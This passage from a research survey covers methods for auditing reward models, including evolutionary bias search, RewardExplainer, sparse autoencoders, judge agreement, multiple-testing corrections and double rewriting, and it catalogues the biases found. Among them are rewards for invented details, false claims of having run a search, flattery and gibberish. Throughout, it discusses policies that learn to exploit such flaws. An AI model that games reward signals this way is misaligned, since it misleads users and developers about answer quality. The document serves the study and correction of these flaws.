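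| Uses long bullet points for TikTok ideas | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | Failed: the effect depends on the rewriter |

The long bullet points had the largest single effect in the study, at 6.37 points, but only with one rewriter. The effects with the other two rewriters were 0.27 and 0.99, so the first rewriter had probably changed something else as well.

"Hope this helps!" failed the test because an attribute counts as a bias only if the judge dislikes it. But the reward model adds about 0.9 points for this empty phrase, enough to turn an even comparison into a 71 per cent preference. A policy trained on the model would be rewarded for ending every answer with it. Many developers would want to know that, so the list of confirmed biases understates what the search found.

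Thirteen topics produced no candidates. Wang and colleagues say that they have probably not exhausted the search space, and they don't conclude that the reward model is unbiased on those topics. The cost of the judge limited the experiments to the Skywork-V2 family, so the yield on other reward models is unknown.

### Does refinement help?

Wang and colleagues compared their deep search with a flat one, which tests all its attributes at once and keeps the best 10. The flat search started with 64 proposals and added four variations on each, for a total of 320 attributes. The deep search also covered 320 attributes, but over five rounds, each building on the survivors of the last. An intermediate version used three rounds, with eight variations per survivor. If no duplicates were merged, the published settings imply about 10,200 rewritten answers per topic for the flat search and 11,300 for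 the deep one, so the two used similar amounts of computation.

The deep search did best, followed by the intermediate one and then the flat one. The ranking was the same on a combined measure that discounts near-duplicates of attributes already counted, and it was roughly consistent across topics.

This is weak evidence because the researchers ran each configuration only once, and just six topics produced attributes that passed the final filter. A lucky set of initial proposals could have decided the result. Wang and colleagues say that rigorous conclusions would require more independent runs. The abstract published in 2026 by ICML, a machine-learning conference, keeps the February version's cautious claim to "show evidence" that evolutionary iteration outperforms flat search.

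A second experiment gives an indirect reason to expect refinement to help. To find out which biases step 2 might miss, Wang and colleagues planted some themselves. They chose three attributes that a simple text-matching rule can detect: opening with a word such as "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They used the same model as both the reward model and the judge. When an answer had the attribute, they added $b$ points to its reward model score and subtracted $b$ points from its judge score. They also added random noise to both scores to stand in for everything else that affects a score.

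For the "Sure" bias, step 2 could propose the right attribute even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect, but its success depended heavily on how often the attribute occurred in the samples. It did best when a good share of the answers had the attribute and a good share lacked it, because the proposing model needs both examples of the attribute and answers without it for comparison.

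Seven of the 10 biases that the search confirmed involved rare attributes, which occurred in 6 per cent or fewer of the sampled answers. If step 2 rarely proposes such attributes, mutation probably supplied many of them.

Wang and colleagues take the success with noisy scores as a sign that the language model may suggest features that look suspicious whatever their scores, as well as attributes that separate high-scoring from low-scoring answers. Opening with "Sure" is a well-known habit of chatbots, so a language model could guess it from general knowledge. That knowledge would help much less with a strange bias such as triple spaces.

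The experiment tested only the search's first set of proposals, with 10 trials per condition. If 5 of 10 trials succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 24 to 76 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search has probably not missed any obvious and pervasive biases, but the experiment provides little evidence about rare ones.

### Explaining the reward model's ranking of two answers

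A simpler approach is to write the list of attributes in advance. Jiang and colleagues did this in 2024 with contrastive explanations, which Wang and colleagues describe as altering responses along each of 15 attributes. If changing an attribute changes which response the reward model scores higher, the attribute helps to explain the original ranking. An auditor who already suspects a particular bias can test it this way without an elaborate search. But a list of 15 attributes is unlikely to include triple spaces, and a broad category such as style or length may hide a narrow preference.

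*RewardExplainer* (He, Du and colleagues) doesn't need such a list. It trains a language model in two stages to read two answers to the same prompt and explain why the reward model scores one higher.

In the first stage, the explainer learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o. In the second, it generated several candidate explanations for each pair, and the researchers tested each candidate by adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Explanations that passed both tests became the preferred examples, and an equal number that failed at least one became the rejected examples. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to make the explainer more likely to write explanations like the preferred ones.

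Suppose the explainer suggests that the reward model scores formal wording higher. The first test is to rewrite "You can expect around 70% accuracy" as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". If the score rises, that supports the explanation. The second test is to make a formal answer plainer, which should lower its score. Testing both directions guards against mistaking a tendency for any edit to raise the score for a preference for formal wording.

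The evaluation used 300 new pairs for each reward model, with three explanations per pair. The table shows the share of explanations that passed both tests when the explainer was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters.

| Source of the explanations | FsfairX-LLaMA3 | Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21.1% | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o, writing freely | 35.6% | 35.0% | 38.1% |
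| RewardExplainer, first stage only | 32.3% | 27.1% | 38.0% |
| RewardExplainer, both stages | 48.4% | 41.4% | 42.9% |

If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, independently of the other, a quarter of explanations would pass by chance. Contrastive explanations did no better than that. The second stage raised the success rate on all three reward models, which suggests that the explainer learned something from the reward model's feedback that it had not learned from GPT-4o's examples. The evaluation somewhat favours RewardExplainer because it uses the same kind of test that selected the training examples, although a different language model did the rewriting.

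Even after both stages, more than half of the explanations failed at least one test. An auditor can't rely on a single explanation, but can collect many, test them and see which recur. The researchers did this with 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B and found six possible biases, including padding, overly polished language and needless confidence ranges.

An accurate explanation needn't describe a bias. RM-Mistral-7B also favoured answers that directly addressed the user's request, as a good reward model should. Wang and colleagues' search measures the judge's preference on every attribute that passes the first filter, whereas *RewardExplainer* first identifies the reward model's preferences and then has to separate the good ones from the bad.

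RewardExplainer also relies on some prior knowledge. Its training data included two collections chosen to cover known patterns of reward hacking, and its first explanations came from GPT-4o, so it may be better at recognising familiar biases than new ones. It can also name only differences between the two answers it reads, so it would miss a bias involving triple spaces if neither answer contained them. Wang and colleagues' mutation step can propose attributes that no sampled answer has, but their search has to run again for every reward model and topic, whereas a trained explainer can interpret a new pair in one pass.

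### Searching inside the reward model

All these methods infer the reward model's preferences from its scores. Another approach is to examine the calculations that produce the scores. As a reward model reads a response, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number seldom has a clear meaning, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a large collection. *SteerRM* (2026) gives the usual training loss:

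$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{h}-\mathrm{Dec}(\mathbf{f})\|^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{f}$ gives the strength of each feature, and $\mathrm{Dec}$ reconstructs the activations from the features. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them stay at zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as an apology or a web address.

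In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) applied this to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on six of its layers, with about 32,000 features per layer. They then took the 2,000 preference pairs whose two responses the model scored most differently and looked for the features responsible.

Removing each feature and rescoring the texts would have taken too long, so they first used the model's gradients to estimate the effect of each removal. They then removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects, one at a time, to measure the real effects. This was about 100 times faster than removing all 32,000. Finally, they read the texts on which the important features were active, guessed what each feature represented, and wrote new responses to check their guesses.

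Some of the preferences they found were plainly undesirable. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score. So did telling the user "You're right" and admitting to being wrong. The model scored responses lower for containing the words "I don't know", and removing the corresponding feature raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. It also gave answers containing web addresses a lower score than an irrelevant fact about Paris.

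The features rarely explained the whole effect. After Riggs and Brinkmann removed four features related to thanks, the score returned to its original level in only two of the variants they tested. Features that responded to film titles and famous names seemed important at first, but the researchers couldn't use them to change scores with new text. They suspect these features detect list items instead. A person's name for a feature is therefore a hypothesis, which needs the same kind of testing as one proposed by a language model.

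In the comments below the post, someone asked whether people could have found the same preferences by reading high-scoring examples and editing them, as developers already do. Riggs replied that he had low expectations for using the current method to find biases in a large dataset without a prior hypothesis, but thought it more useful for isolating a cause. For example, someone who shortens a response may also delete its final punctuation, and the features can reveal that second change. Riggs and Brinkmann did not run the comparison the commenter asked for, so their results don't show that the autoencoder found anything an attentive reader would have missed.

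Another commenter counted web addresses in the human preference data used to train the model. They appeared only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred response in 199. The labels were therefore one source of the model's bias against web addresses. Adv-RM can miss this kind of error because it relies on disagreement between two reward models, whereas a search through internal features does not.

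Later methods mostly use sparse autoencoders to study biases or topics that researchers have already chosen. *SteerRM* creates pairs of responses that differ in format or style and looks for the features that respond to the difference, so someone must first decide which formats or styles to vary. *SAFER* (2025) examines responses from a safety dataset and keeps the features rated most relevant to safety. *BiasReducer* (2026) measures a reward model's sensitivity to attributes such as length and confidence, then adjusts the model's final layer.

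*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the features to detect unstable preferences without retraining the model. This could help an auditor choose which cases to send to a judge, but the auditor would still have to put the pattern of active features into words. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds an autoencoder into the reward model, so each score can be traced to a few features. This requires training a new reward model, so it doesn't help someone auditing an existing one.

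An auditor who searches internal features doesn't need a list of suspected biases, but does need access to the model's activations, a trained autoencoder and texts that activate the relevant features. Wang and colleagues' search for biases that can be stated in words needs only the reward model's scores. Their early attempt to find undesirable features that raise the reward was less fruitful than that search, though they still consider the approach viable.

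## Deciding whether a suspected error is an error

Every search described so far ends with a disagreement, but a disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong. In Wang and colleagues' search, for example, a suspected bias is an attribute that raises the reward model's score but that the judge rates as worse. Both conditions would also hold if the reward model were right and the judge were biased. They could also hold by chance, or because the rewriting model changed something besides the attribute.

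### People, language models and gold rewards as judges

| Judge | Cost | Noise | Errors it may share with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The highest per verdict | Two annotators often give different verdicts on the same pair | Tastes that annotators also expressed in the training labels, such as a liking for lists |
| A language model | Lower, though still the main cost of Wang and colleagues' search | Verdicts can depend on the order of the responses and on the choice of model | Habits from similar training data, such as a liking for vague answers |
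| A gold reward in a simulation | As low as for any reward model | None | Any error, because the simulation treats the gold scores as correct |

Shared errors do the most harm because the search does not find them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured the extent of this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, using pairs of responses in which one version had more of a feature such as vagueness or flattery. For each of five features, people judged 100 pairs, with three verdicts per pair, and the majority verdict served as the reference.

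Both the reward models and the language-model judges chose vague answers far more often than people did, so a language-model judge would miss much of that error. The language-model judges also chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, so an auditor who relied on those judges would have concluded that the reward models penalized flattery too much.

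Similar overall rates can hide disagreement about particular pairs. The reward models contradicted the human majority on 40.6 per cent of the flattery pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected if both chose at random. The two disagreed on only about 15 per cent of the list pairs, because people liked lists too. Someone who thinks chatbots use too many lists would need a standard other than human preference to call the reward models' preference for lists an error.

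For some questions, an answer key can replace the judge. Fein and colleagues tested for biases on benchmarks including GSM8K-MC (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (general-knowledge questions). The key shows which response is correct, but not whether a correct answer is too vague or too flattering.

### How often judges agree

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that two people gave the same verdict on about 63 per cent of pairs when ties counted as a verdict, and on about 81 per cent when ties were left out. These figures are a widely used reference point, and *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, still compares its judges with them.

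How often people agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56 per cent of the time. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators answered the narrower question of whether a response broke a stated rule, and they agreed on 88.9 per cent of cases.

Language models match people's preferences on roughly 70 to 80 per cent of pairs in several recent studies. Agreement was 81.3 per cent for conversations about dementia care in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) and 75.3 per cent for the best judge in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). In *STATe-of-Thoughts* it was 72 per cent, well above the rate at which two people agreed. All three figures measure agreement with a majority of annotators, which is less erratic than one person's judgement, so the comparison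 with two people somewhat overstates the language model's advantage.

Agreement also falls as responses get closer in quality. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) had two language models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, rank four responses to each prompt. The models' rank correlation was 0.48, so they put about 74 per cent of pairs in the same order. When GPT-4.1 ranked a deliberately good response first and a deliberately bad one last, Gemini agreed 99.8 per cent of the time. Subtle errors usually involve similar responses, which judges compare least reliably.

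Raw percentages can overstate agreement, because two judges who both favour the same side most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), language-model judges agreed 78 per cent of the time, but a version of kappa for several judges was only 0.39. These averages imply that the judges would have agreed on about 64 per cent of the pairs by chance.

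When an audit checks a reward model against a judge that is right three-quarters of the time, the judge can be wrong in most of the disagreements. Suppose the reward model misranks 10 per cent of pairs and the judge independently misranks 25 per cent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on $0.10\times0.75+0.90\times0.25=0.30$ of the pairs. The judge is wrong in three-quarters of those disagreements.

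If three judges are each right 75 per cent of the time and make errors independently, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time. Language models do not make errors independently. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the majority of three language models matched the experts on 69.2 per cent of samples, no better than the best single model, although a margin of error of 9.4 points makes the comparison rough. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight language-model judges pooled together did worse than one small model trained on human preferences.

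A judge's random mistakes do less damage to a claim about a bias than to a claim about a single response. If people would prefer the original version in 90 per cent of pairs, a judge that errs at random on a quarter of them will still prefer it in 70 per cent. A hundred pairs are enough to make the direction clear. But if the judge shares the reward model's bias, the resulting errors don't average out, however many pairs the auditor collects.

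### Why searching makes false alarms likelier

A search keeps the candidates that look most extreme, and a noisy measurement can look extreme by luck. An auditor who tests 100 attributes that have no effect on the reward model, each at the 5 per cent level, will get five false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of having none is about 0.6 per cent.

The size of an apparent effect is also misleading. If each of the 100 estimates has a standard error of 0.3 points, the largest will be about 0.75 points on average, even though every true effect is zero. In this invented case, luck alone would produce a larger effect than the 0.41 points that first drew attention to triple spaces.

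Selecting from more candidates makes the problem worse when the score is biased. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), three language models translated Yoruba into English, scored their own translations and kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 attempts. The models' bias towards their own output grew with the number of attempts.

The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each candidate has to reach 0.05 per cent instead of 5 per cent, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5 per cent. But more real errors go undetected, because in a one-sided test an estimate must lie 3.3 standard errors above zero instead of 1.6. An effect that would just have passed the old threshold needs about four times as many pairs to pass the new one.

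An auditor can make this correction smaller by searching on one set of data and testing the finalists on another. Luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the correction has to cover only the finalists. Wang and colleagues try 320 attributes on each topic, then test at most 10 on a held-out validation set, multiplying each p-value by the number of finalists. An attribute has to pass at the 5 per cent level for both the reward model and the judge. The researchers then remove duplicates and keep only the attributes they consider undesirable to people.

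This left 17 candidates, which they committed to testing on a final set of prompts that no earlier stage had used. For each candidate, they calculated a p-value with each of three rewriting models, doubled the middle one, and multiplied it by 17 as another Bonferroni correction. The result had to be below 0.01, so results from at least two rewriters had to support the claim. For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.30 give 0.0002 × 2 × 17 = 0.0068, and the candidate passes despite the third p-value.

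Some of the seven candidates that failed this test may be real biases that missed the stricter threshold, but the phrase "Hope this helps!" shows why the final set was needed. The phrase must have had a win rate significantly below 0.5 in validation to become a candidate, yet on the final set the judge showed no preference for or against it. The apparent preference against it in validation had either disappeared or was too small to detect.

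Simulated searches can also find apparent errors by chance, which is why Adv-RM's strict criterion requires a response's gold reward to be far below average. A final test set works only once, because it becomes part of the search if the auditor revises the candidates after seeing the results and retests them on the same prompts.

### Rewrites that change more than the attribute

Testing a suspected error on fresh data guards against chance results, but it doesn't remove a fault that recurs in every sample. For example, a language model asked to change the tone of responses may also correct their spelling, and the reward model may be responding to the spelling.

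Wang and colleagues chose their three rewriters from different companies so that one model's habits are less likely to determine the result. They also check whether the rewrites contain the intended attribute. Triple spaces appeared in 99.2 per cent of the rewrites that were meant to have them. Long bullet points for TikTok ideas appeared in only 77.3 per cent of the rewrites and were already in 29.7 per cent of the originals, so many of those pairs didn't differ as intended. GPT-5-mini made this check and was also one of the three rewriters, so the check is less independent than it could be.

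Different rewriters may still share a habit. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting every response twice. If $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ is a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute and $\mathrm{Re}(y,0)$ is one that lacks it, the estimated effect for a response that started without the attribute is

$$\delta=r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big)-r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

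If a response started with the attribute, the method removes the attribute and then restores it. Either way, the method compares the two rewritten texts and discards the original.

One of their examples is a film review that begins with a vowel and is full of typos. The reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, correcting the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero.

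Reber and colleagues repeated this on many reviews, adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, the estimates from single rewrites and from a simple comparison of averages moved further from zero. The true effect is almost certainly zero, and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to that.

The rewriting method is provably unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and they must affect the score by the same amount whether or not the attribute is present. Length could easily violate the first assumption, since a model may add padding when it lengthens an answer and drop facts when it shortens one. There is also no objective measure of rewrite quality, so someone still has to read a sample.

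The correction can change whether a suspected bias appears real. On several leading reward models, comparing average scores gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. A developer who trusted the averages might penalise length to correct a bias that was mostly absent. The extra rewriting is cheap, with both rounds costing about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

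Double rewriting measures what a reward model responds to, but not whether it should. Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed the second question by asking people to judge pairs made with this method. Wang and colleagues compare each rewrite with the original response, so an unintended change that all three of their rewriters tend to make could still affect their estimates. Triple spaces are unusually easy to isolate because a short script can insert them without a rewriter.

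### What a paired test can clear

Even a well-made pair answers only a limited question. Hahm and colleagues trained a language model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half its answers were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", while the other half were poor or harmful and didn't mention it. They then used best-of-N sampling, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

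The researchers scored answers with four outside reward models that had not been trained on this language model's answers. They first tested the reward models on pairs of similar responses to 1,000 prompts, one with the keyword and one without. All four usually scored the response without the keyword higher. But on the trained model's own answers, all four gave higher average scores to those with the keyword.

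| Reward model | Share of pairs in which it preferred the "AI" version | Average score in best-of-N sampling, with "AI" | Average score in best-of-N sampling, without "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

As $N$ rose, all four reward models selected a larger share of answers that mentioned "AI". In the paired test, however, the keyword lowered Skywork's average score by about 4.5 points. The two results are compatible because, among the trained model's answers, those with the keyword were much better in other ways and so scored 31 points higher.

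The reward models were mostly right if an error is defined as a reversed ranking. When people chose the best and worst of four answers, the best mentioned "AI" and the worst didn't in 36 per cent of cases, while the reverse happened in 1.3 per cent. But the developer would still end up with a chatbot that mentions AI too often. The same procedure amplified brand promotion and political propaganda when Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on answers with those biases.

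The paired test does detect a reward model that has learned to reward the keyword itself. One trained on preference pairs from the biased language model scored the "AI" version higher in 76.9 per cent of pairs. A reward model that passes has shown no average preference for the keyword on the tested prompts when the responses are otherwise roughly equal. It may still favour the keyword on a particular topic, as Skywork did with triple spaces, and selecting high-scoring answers may make the keyword more common if good answers tend to contain it.

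To predict that amplification, an auditor can sample the policy's own responses and compare the average scores of those with and without the attribute. Reber and colleagues rightly reject this comparison as a measure of what the reward model responds to. But it suits this prediction, because best-of-N sampling selects whole responses and so favors any attribute that tends to accompany quality. When Hahm and colleagues made the answers with and without "AI" about equally good, the share of answers mentioning "AI" did not rise.

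They built the link between quality and keyword deliberately, and say it is still unknown whether such links arise in ordinary training.

### When people reasonably disagree

Some disagreements have no right answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people called the two options equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. A reward model that prefers one of two equally good options has not made an error, and forcing annotators to choose would create labels that look like evidence of a preference they don't have. A pair that nobody can judge should be set aside, like the unreadable clips in experiments with synthetic behaviour.

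One of the 17 candidates in the bias search was a suggestion to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory was causing distress. Some readers would find this considerate and others patronising. Even if most readers held one view, that would not make the other unreasonable.

Three verdicts per pair are too few for an auditor to recognise such a case. If opinion is evenly divided, three randomly chosen people will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. With more verdicts, the auditor can compare the split among people with the probability that the reward model predicts. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer the first response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that scores the first response 0.2 points higher predicts that split, while one that scores it 3 points higher predicts that 95 per cent will prefer it. Both models rank the pair the same way, but the second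 is far too confident, and the auditor can report that error without deciding which response is better.

A more specific standard can also settle what would otherwise be a matter of taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gives judges a rubric describing what a particular user wants, and a language model and human annotators favoured the same response in 97.5 per cent of 2,830 pairs. The pairs were easy, though, since people gave the better responses an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. The auditor has to choose the standard before the search begins, because anyone who picks it after seeing the disagreements can usually find one by which the reward model is wrong.

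## The kinds of subtle error these searches find

After choosing a judge and a standard, an auditor can sort the errors by what the reward model gets wrong. The model may reward a surface artefact, apply a preference only to some prompts, reward responses that look credible but aren't true, score good responses too low, extrapolate wrongly, or assign odd values to single words. An error can be of more than one kind. For example, Skywork rewards triple spaces, which are a surface artefact, but only on some topics.

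### Surface artefacts and preferences that depend on the prompt

Adv-RM found a different artefact in each of the three public reward models it attacked: a repeated prompt, random text in the middle of a long response, and missing punctuation. Bukharin and colleagues measured how often such responses outscored better ones, but not how much missing punctuation alone changes a score. Measuring that would require deleting the punctuation from good responses and scoring them again.

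Wang and colleagues used paired rewrites of this sort to test seven formatting attributes, including bold text, lists and emojis, on two sets of prompts. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, Skywork-V2-8B favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. They took the seven attributes from earlier work to check their method, so their search didn't find the list preference. The preference may not be an error, because the test measured only the reward model's scores.

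### Credibility without truth

One of Wang and colleagues' topics was questions about plausible events that never happened. For example, a user asked whether a newspaper had corrected a poll only on its website. The original answer was that the language model couldn't provide information about specific articles. The rewritten answer added a denial from the newspaper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe". The search had already found that the reward model favours unsourced quotations like this one.

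The researchers then tested a broader attribute they had written by hand, which was the presence of specific invented details about the event that are false but not obviously so. They told the rewriting models to preserve each answer's length and tone, and whether it refused or complied. The invented details raised the reward model's score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them in only 15.6 per cent of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that score gap corresponds to a 93 per cent preference for the false version.

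This effect is about twice as large as the quotation's. The search had found one instance of a bias, and people reading its results found a stronger and more general description. They wrote it before seeing any results on the final test set, so they couldn't have fitted it to those results.

The reward model may give higher scores to answers with specific detail, whether or not the detail is true. Specific detail usually does make an answer more helpful. An auditor could check this by adding true details to answers about real events. If these raise the score about as much as false details do, that would suggest that truth makes little difference to the score.

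Another candidate bias on the same topic is in favour of answers that claim to have run a search and report its findings. About 15 per cent of the sampled answers already made such a claim. If the reward model does favour these claims, training would only have to make them more common, whereas a policy would be unlikely to produce triple spaces by chance.

Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, found similar preferences at OpenAI with a method called ARGO. A language model writes rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria, and a second language model uses each rubric to judge a fixed set of response pairs. Reinforcement learning then favours the rubrics whose verdicts best match the reward model's. The objective is

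$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x),\ P_{\text{judge}}(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,\text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical.

A top-scoring rubric for a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences rewarded concrete output, such as code or lists, even when it contained minor inaccuracies. It also rewarded a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. A rubric for a second reward model, trained on the preferences of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better, penalised false claims of having done something, such as sending an email. The two groups also saw different prompts and responses, so their preferences may not explain the whole difference.

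ARGO describes what a reward model prefers, but someone still has to decide which preferences are errors. The description is also incomplete. For the reward model trained on ordinary users, the rubrics matched its choices on about 76 per cent of new pairs.

Sodhi and colleagues also studied a reward model for web pages. It scored a page with a better layout higher even though some of the page's buttons were broken. People had trained the model by comparing how pages looked, so the score roughly matched its training, but it is an error for a developer who wants pages that work.

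### Good responses scored too low

REFORM found false negatives by steering a well-behaved policy towards low scores, but misspellings and stray capitals made some of them hard to interpret. Fein and colleagues obtained cleaner examples by adding a short expression of doubt to answers whose correctness was known. Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ the same answer after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should produce this order:

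$$r(C)\ \ge\ r(C+U)\ \ge\ r(I+U)\ \ge\ r(I)$$

A reward model can acceptably score a correct answer slightly lower for expressing doubt, but it makes an error if it scores that answer below a confident wrong one. Adding doubt to the correct answers lowered the five reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated confidently than when it expressed doubt, although the doubtful version should rank higher.

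Several recent reward models also chose correct answers less often when they were padded. Fein and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, comparing a wrong answer (184 words on average) with a concise correct one (171 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). The models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and the researchers think this may have overcorrected it.

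Neither of these errors came from an adaptive search. Apart from REFORM and ReQueST's search for low predicted rewards, the searches described so far mainly look for responses or attributes that score too high, so the shortage of false negatives in their results is only weak evidence that such errors are rare.

### Extrapolation beyond the training data

A reward model can also learn a pattern that is right on its training data and extend it to cases where it is wrong. In the simplest example, ReQueST's navigation model kept rewarding movement past the goal.

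Zhang and colleagues found a more extreme error, in which gibberish received high scores. In one version of their attack, a Qwen language model wrote a response as a list of token numbers, and the researchers decoded it with the vocabulary of Skywork-V2-8B, where the same numbers stand for different text. The results were repetitive fragments and tokens from several languages. They scored 33.64 on average, and 97.6 per cent of them scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

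Since random tokens score badly, the reward model must be overrating particular patterns that optimisation can find but random sampling almost never will. The score also rose sharply when the reward model processed the full response, so a search limited to short strings might have missed the problem.

### Odd values for single words

When responses are very short, an auditor can test every possible one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* reports such a test on ten leading open reward models. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the researchers scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for reward models based on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those based on Gemma. This is not active querying, because no score affects which token is tested next.

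Two small reward models from the same developer ranked words very differently. One put "freedom" first, while the other put "love" first and also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

Their lowest scores were more worrying. The first model scored "pathologist" at −9.25, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31. The second scored "homosexuals" at −11.31, the second-lowest score in its vocabulary and below "jihadists" at −11.06. It is hard to defend ranking a word for a group of people below nearly every other token, including fragments of computer code, even if a low score may be reasonable because the word hardly answers the question. The researchers suspect that words for minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training responses, so the reward model learns to penalise the words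 themselves. Classifiers that detect hate speech have a similar fault.

Many of the reward models also favoured common words. After the researchers controlled for emotional tone, this preference remained significant in five of the ten models when the prompt asked for the greatest thing and in eight when it asked for the worst. They think the preference may come from the language models that reward models are built from, since language models learn how often words occur.

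The wording of the prompt also changed how finely the reward models distinguished between answers. Scores varied more with tone among positive words when the prompt asked for the best thing, and tended to vary more among negative words when it asked for the worst. Annotators normally say which response is better, and the researchers worry that this leaves reward models less sensitive to differences between harmful responses. One-word answers provide only limited evidence of this, because a word's meaning in a real response depends on the words around it.

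### Errors found by testing hypotheses chosen in advance

Researchers who already suspect a bias can measure it without a search. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions with known answers, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used pairs of responses that people had also judged.

| Suspected bias | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Fein and colleagues | An older reward model favoured long answers; several newer ones penalised them |
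| Length | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs |
| Lists | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs |
| Jargon and vagueness | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Reward models contradicted most human judges on more than half the pairs |
| Sycophancy | Fein and colleagues | Reward models agreed with a user's wrong suggestion 24–63% of the time, on questions they otherwise got right |
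| Answer order | Fein and colleagues | Moving the correct answer changed results by 2–28% |
| Style of particular language models | Fein and colleagues | Average correlation with the score of about 0.1, rising to 0.2–0.4 for some language models |

The two studies' results on length differ, possibly because they used different kinds of questions and different reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues used everyday questions and reward models trained on an earlier version of Skywork's preference data. Fein and colleagues used mathematics problems, and three of their five reward models came from the later Skywork-V2 family. An auditor can't assume that a length bias measured on one reward model will have the same direction in another.

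For the style test, Fein and colleagues compared how likely each response was under one language model with how likely it was under a panel of others, then checked whether the reward rose or fell with that difference. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in the ranking of scores. A bias of this size would be almost impossible to notice by reading responses, and a policy that wrote in the favoured style could score well without being better.

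Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the biases to the training labels. When only one response in a training pair used a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. In the test pairs, having more of a feature correlated with the reward models' choices at +0.36 and with people's at −0.12, averaged across all five features. The reward models had apparently learned much stronger preferences from modest imbalances in the labels.

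Most of these biases were well known before the searches began, including those towards length, list formatting, sycophancy and overconfidence. Fein and colleagues present answer order and model style as new for reward models, but they found each by testing a hypothesis. Researchers already knew that language models in general favour certain answer positions.

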